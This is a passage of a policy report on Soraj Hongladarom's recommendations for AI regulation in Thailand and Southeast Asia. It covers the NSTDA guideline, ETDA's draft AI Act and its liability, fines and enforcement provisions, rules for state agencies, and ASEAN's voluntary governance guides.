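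Coeckelbergh, drawing on Ess and others, argues that people from different cultures should find common ground in such disagreements through continuing dialogue instead of fixing it beforehand. That common ground could include human rights alongside other values. This approach is closer to Hongladarom's 2023 position than to his 2024 essay, where he chooses the point of agreement in advance. In Thailand, it would mean inviting Muslims and other minorities to help decide what the rules are for, not only asking them whether they can accept a Buddhist answer.

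Coeckelbergh doubts that such an open dialogue is likely in the current political climate, since nationalist governments may treat other cultures as enemies or use ethical principles for their own ends. As a fallback, he proposes a minimal contract that states accept because they would all be worse off without one. A similar bargain might be possible within Thailand. Buddhists, Muslims and liberals could agree to limit facial recognition without first agreeing on the Buddhist idea of emptiness. Buddhists could support the limit because it reduces suffering, Muslims because it protects life and religion, and liberals because it protects individual rights.

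## What does he recommend for Thailand and Southeast Asia, and how far have governments gone?

Hongladarom wants enforceable rules on AI, courts independent enough to apply them, and cooperation between Southeast Asian governments. By late 2026 Thailand had drafted an AI law with penalties but had not enacted it. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had issued only voluntary guides.

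### His recommendations

His most specific advice is in his January 2021 article for MIT Technology Review. He argued that companies and government agencies should be publicly accountable for the AI they use, and that this requires effective legal and political mechanisms and an independent judiciary. He also placed the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a doubtful use is harmless, so citizens wouldn't need to wait until they could prove damage. People can accept this advice without accepting his Buddhist reasons for it.

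In June 2022 he told The Good Robot that the rules should deter abuse without crippling innovation. He also said no group in society should be marginalised or neglected.

His advice for the region is less detailed. AsiaGlobal Online, a University of Hong Kong publication, summarises an undated article in which he warns that AI can serve "nefarious data collection and manipulation" and says it is vital that countries in the region govern its use together. His 2020 chapter "AI for Social Good: Buddhist Compassion as a Solution" appeared in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, a report by APRU, an association of Pacific Rim universities. The report's main message is that AI brings social good only when governments set adequate rules for the use of data, which is close to his own view. His writing on pluralism also suggests a global framework with room for local norms, though this is more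 a philosophical position than a plan for a treaty or institution.

These recommendations give lawmakers a direction, but leave them to choose a regulator, set the penalties and decide which uses are doubtful.

### The NSTDA guideline

Hongladarom has also advised on official guidance. NSTDA names him as one of 13 advisers to its 2022 guideline, and he is the only one from a humanities faculty. Most of the others are engineers and computer scientists, and the rest include a legal scholar and people from industry. A working group of four NSTDA staff supported them. The list doesn't show which passages, if any, he contributed.

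The drafters based the text on the European Commission's expert guidelines for trustworthy AI and the national guideline. The table shows how the Thai principles correspond.

| National guideline (2021) | NSTDA guideline (2022) |
|---|---|
| Competitiveness and sustainable development | No principle on competitiveness; sustainable development comes under human oversight |
| Law, ethics and international standards | Human oversight and human agency (a partial match) |
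| Transparency and accountability | Transparency and explainability; accountability |
| Security and privacy | Privacy; security and safety |
| Fairness | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Reliability | Reliability |

The drafters had seen the competitiveness principle but left it out. They kept some of the concern behind it, since they write in the introduction that they graded the obligations to avoid obstructing or delaying development.

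The NSTDA guideline also extends transparency beyond the supervising agency. Under it, people should know when they are using AI and understand how it uses their data, and developers should fit their explanations to the expertise of the person asking. A rejected loan applicant would benefit more from this guideline than from the national one. Its fairness principle includes *samakkhi* (สามัคคี), unity or harmony, which the national guideline lacks.

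NSTDA's drafters sort 38 numbered practices into three levels by the harm that ignoring them could cause, rather than letting organisations choose their own target level. Researchers must follow level 1 practices and should follow level 2 practices, while level 3 consists of best practice. Some level 1 duties don't apply to early-stage projects. Where a practice leaves room for choice, researchers must first consult a superior or the relevant committee.

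The drafters also adopted the four risk groups that the European Commission had proposed in 2021, from unacceptable to minimal. Their high-risk group includes exam scoring, technology that identifies people, software that screens job applicants, and tools for police and courts. This is stricter than the national guideline and closer to what Hongladarom recommends. But it covers only NSTDA and its partners, so it doesn't bind the police or banks.

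### From draft principles to a draft law

The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which is drafting Thailand's AI law, consulted on draft principles from 9 May to 23 June 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Business registration requirement in Principles of Artificial Intelligence Act*). The principles focused on high-risk uses and were meant to balance public rights and innovation (Tortermvasana, 2025, *Comments sought for principles of AI draft*, Bangkok Post). Sak Segkhoonthod, an ETDA adviser, said that Thailand had so far relied on soft law and now needed a statute. ETDA planned to send the principles to the cabinet by the end of July (Leesa-Nguansuk, 2025, *An intelligent approach to AI governance*).

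A year later, ETDA consulted the public again, this time on a full draft Act. Baker McKenzie's *Thailand draft AI Act seven key implications* (2026) gives 9 July 2026 as the release date and 14 August as the end of the hearing. Most accounts agree on that release date, but Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) gives 2 July.

ETDA then had to review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the text before the responsible ministry could ask the cabinet to approve it in principle. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) estimates that the law could take six to twenty-four months to come into force, which would be between early 2027 and mid-2028.

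The AI bill had probably not passed the cabinet by the autumn. bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) reports that on 20 October the cabinet reviewed 39 bills it had already approved. Five were with the Council of State, which checks legal drafting and is where a newly approved AI bill would most likely be, but these concern disability, a university in Nan, cannabis, start-ups and accommodation. Another 32 were already in parliament. The newspaper names only some of these, and the AI bill isn't among them, but it would have had to move unusually fast to reach parliament in the two months after the consultation closed.

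### What the draft would change

The draft Act would make accountability much stronger. Under the national guideline, a developer and a client could each blame the other, but the Act would make them jointly liable even if neither acted deliberately or carelessly. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, their only defences would be force majeure, the victim's own conduct, or compliance with an official order. The last defence could matter a good deal in Thailand, because a company that supplied surveillance on government orders might escape liability.

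Strict liability also makes it easier for injured people to claim, since they wouldn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. But it applies only after the harm, whereas Hongladarom wants the burden of proof to apply beforehand. The draft prohibits two kinds of AI: systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques and systems that cause broad, unfair discrimination by processing irrelevant data. A new national committee could add others. Providers could go ahead with most other systems without first showing that they are harmless.

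Face-recognition cameras at a railway station, for example, aren't on the list of prohibited systems, and they would count as high-risk only if the government designated them by royal decree. The provider would then have to build a system that is fair, transparent and under meaningful human control, and the operator would have to manage risks, assign capable staff and keep logs. Neither would have to show that passengers are better off with the cameras. A separate decree could require a licence before deployment, which would come closer to Hongladarom's test, but it's not yet clear which systems would need one or what an applicant would have to prove.

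The fines might be too small to deter large companies. They range from 1 million to 5 million baht, roughly $30,000 to $150,000, which a multinational could treat as a running cost. It would probably worry more about compensation claims or losing access to the Thai market. The regulator could ask a court to suspend a service or order a recall. If the provider still didn't comply, the regulator could ask the court to make internet providers block the system.

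Courts would therefore have an important role, as Hongladarom recommends. But according to Tilleke & Gibbins, the regulator would need a minister's approval before asking a court for a suspension. The minister might withhold approval if the system belonged to a government agency, and then even an independent court couldn't rule on the case. Tanaset (2026), in *Governance Meets Reality*, instead describes ETDA as having its own authority to suspend or block a service. On that reading, ETDA could act faster, with less judicial control. Rajah & Tann Asia add that the draft doesn't clearly name a single regulator, and expect regulators in each industry to write many of the rules.

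### Rules for government agencies

The draft has separate measures for the state. Tanaset, who works for a Thai government policy office, says it would introduce a public register of government AI systems and require ethical impact assessments. The register could be especially useful for public accountability, because journalists and citizens can't question a system they don't know about. How useful it is will depend on whether security agencies have to list their systems.

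ETDA also wants to bind state agencies sooner, by making AI governance guidelines mandatory for every agency that uses AI. Its chief executive, Chaichana Mitrpant, announced the proposal at an event in Bangkok on 29 June 2026, according to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*. The change still needed approval, and no later report shows that it has taken effect. Even if it does, it may not give citizens a claim in court.

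ETDA has concentrated on training and practical tools. It released a playbook of 12 toolkits for ethical impact assessment and ran, with the banking sector, what Tanaset calls the country's first AI red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. After a student used generative AI to alter a classmate's picture and circulated it, ETDA trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics. It also adapted UNESCO's impact assessment for schools, so that teachers, parents and pupils could identify risks together. UNESCO's 2025 readiness assessment of Thailand is broader, covering the country's laws, society, economy, research and infrastructure. Such work can help well-meaning organisations, but it does little about those that choose to ignore the advice.

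The Manushya Foundation, a Thai human rights organisation, wants binding human rights safeguards because of surveillance in Thailand's southern border provinces, where most people are Malay Muslims and the state has fought an insurgency since 2004. Voluntary guidance is a weak protection there because the authorities who carry out the surveillance also decide whether to follow the guidance. People under suspicion may also be reluctant to complain to them.

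Hongladarom shares the worry about state surveillance, and his demand for judicial independence makes most sense where the state is the one using the technology. He also told The Good Robot that some applications may bring tangible benefits, so he would presumably judge each use separately. The burden of proof he proposes would still be difficult for the authorities in the south, who would have to show that their cameras do not harm the people they record.

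The draft Act offers those people less certainty. Its high-risk areas include national security, so military systems could face stricter duties, but the government would decide which systems to designate and could exempt further systems by royal decree. Manushya's case for binding rights is strong here because these safeguards would depend on the government choosing to restrict itself.

### The case for waiting

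Some Thai officials have warned that early regulation could stifle the technology. Their concern is reasonable for a country that depends heavily on foreign AI. Under the draft, foreign providers that serve Thai customers would have to appoint a local representative, in some cases with unlimited liability. A large company could afford this, but a smaller one might not offer its product in Thailand.

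Rules can also become outdated, and a statute is harder to revise than a manual. The draft Act deals with this by leaving many details to later decrees. But Rajah & Tann Asia point out that it gives limited guidance on which preventive measures would be adequate or how compliance would be assessed, and companies may find it as hard to plan for unwritten decrees as for strict rules.

Chaichanok Chidchob, the digital economy minister in 2026, takes a different view from the cautious officials. He argued at the June event that governance doesn't slow innovation, because it creates trust and people adopt what they trust. He also wants to make trust a national competitive advantage, which turns the competitiveness principle into a reason to regulate. The draft reflects the same idea, since companies that follow approved best practice could have an advantage when they apply for government investment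 promotion. The argument works as long as safe products are also the ones that sell, but it gives a government little reason to limit a profitable system that harms people who aren't its customers.

Hongladarom shares the officials' wish to protect innovation, but the burden of proof he would place on developers is in some tension with it. The effects of a new product are often uncertain, and a developer who has to prove it harmless may never release it. The draft's regulatory sandbox might help, because companies could test AI in regulated sectors under supervision and gather the evidence he asks for. The Act would also exempt research before release, so the burden would fall mainly on deployment, where other people bear the risk.

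### Cooperation in Southeast Asia

ASEAN's member states have agreed on principles but not on duties. ASEAN published a guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI a year later (Fong, 2026, *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*). The first guide's seven principles match the seven in the NSTDA guideline almost one for one, and they don't include competitiveness.

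Governments chose a voluntary guide partly because they didn't want to follow Europe too quickly. EU representatives toured the region in early 2023 to promote their approach, according to LSE's *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation* (2024). Officials in several ASEAN states replied that the EU was pushing for global rules before it fully understood the technology's risks and benefits.

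The result falls well short of the cooperation that Hongladarom called vital. Fulcrum's *Agentic AI on social media platforms in Southeast Asia* notes that ASEAN's framework has no enforcement mechanisms. To show why this matters for manipulation, it gives the example of automated moderation, which works much worse in languages with little digital data, such as Burmese and Khmer, and so may miss coded hate speech. A regulator in Bangkok can't solve this alone, since the platform, the people posting and the people at risk may all be in different countries.

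Competition for investment makes binding cooperation harder. In 2024 Google committed $1 billion to a data centre in Thailand, and Microsoft announced a $2.2 billion investment in Malaysia, according to CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*. A government that adopts strict rules alone may fear losing the next project to a neighbour. Shared minimum rules would reduce that fear, which is a good practical argument for Hongladarom's position and doesn't depend on his philosophy.

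Governments have cooperated more on related matters. Thailand chaired the negotiations for ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which concluded in May 2026, with signing planned for November. In July it launched SHIELD, a hub through which ten founding countries share data on cross-border cybercrime and fraud. SHIELD addresses manipulation by criminals, but Hongladarom also worries about governments, and such a hub gives the police of several countries more data.

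National laws are bringing the region's approaches to AI closer together than ASEAN has. Vietnam was the first country in Southeast Asia to enact a dedicated AI law, and Rajah & Tann Asia describe both it and the Thai draft as risk-based, like the EU's AI Act. Shared categories would make it easier for regulators to work together, but they could also leave less room for the local norms that Hongladarom values. Mitrpant also argued for local variation in June, when he compared AI governance to a traditional Thai massage, which has to suit the person receiving it. He was referring to differences in the risks that countries, industries and organisations face, rather than in their moral traditions.
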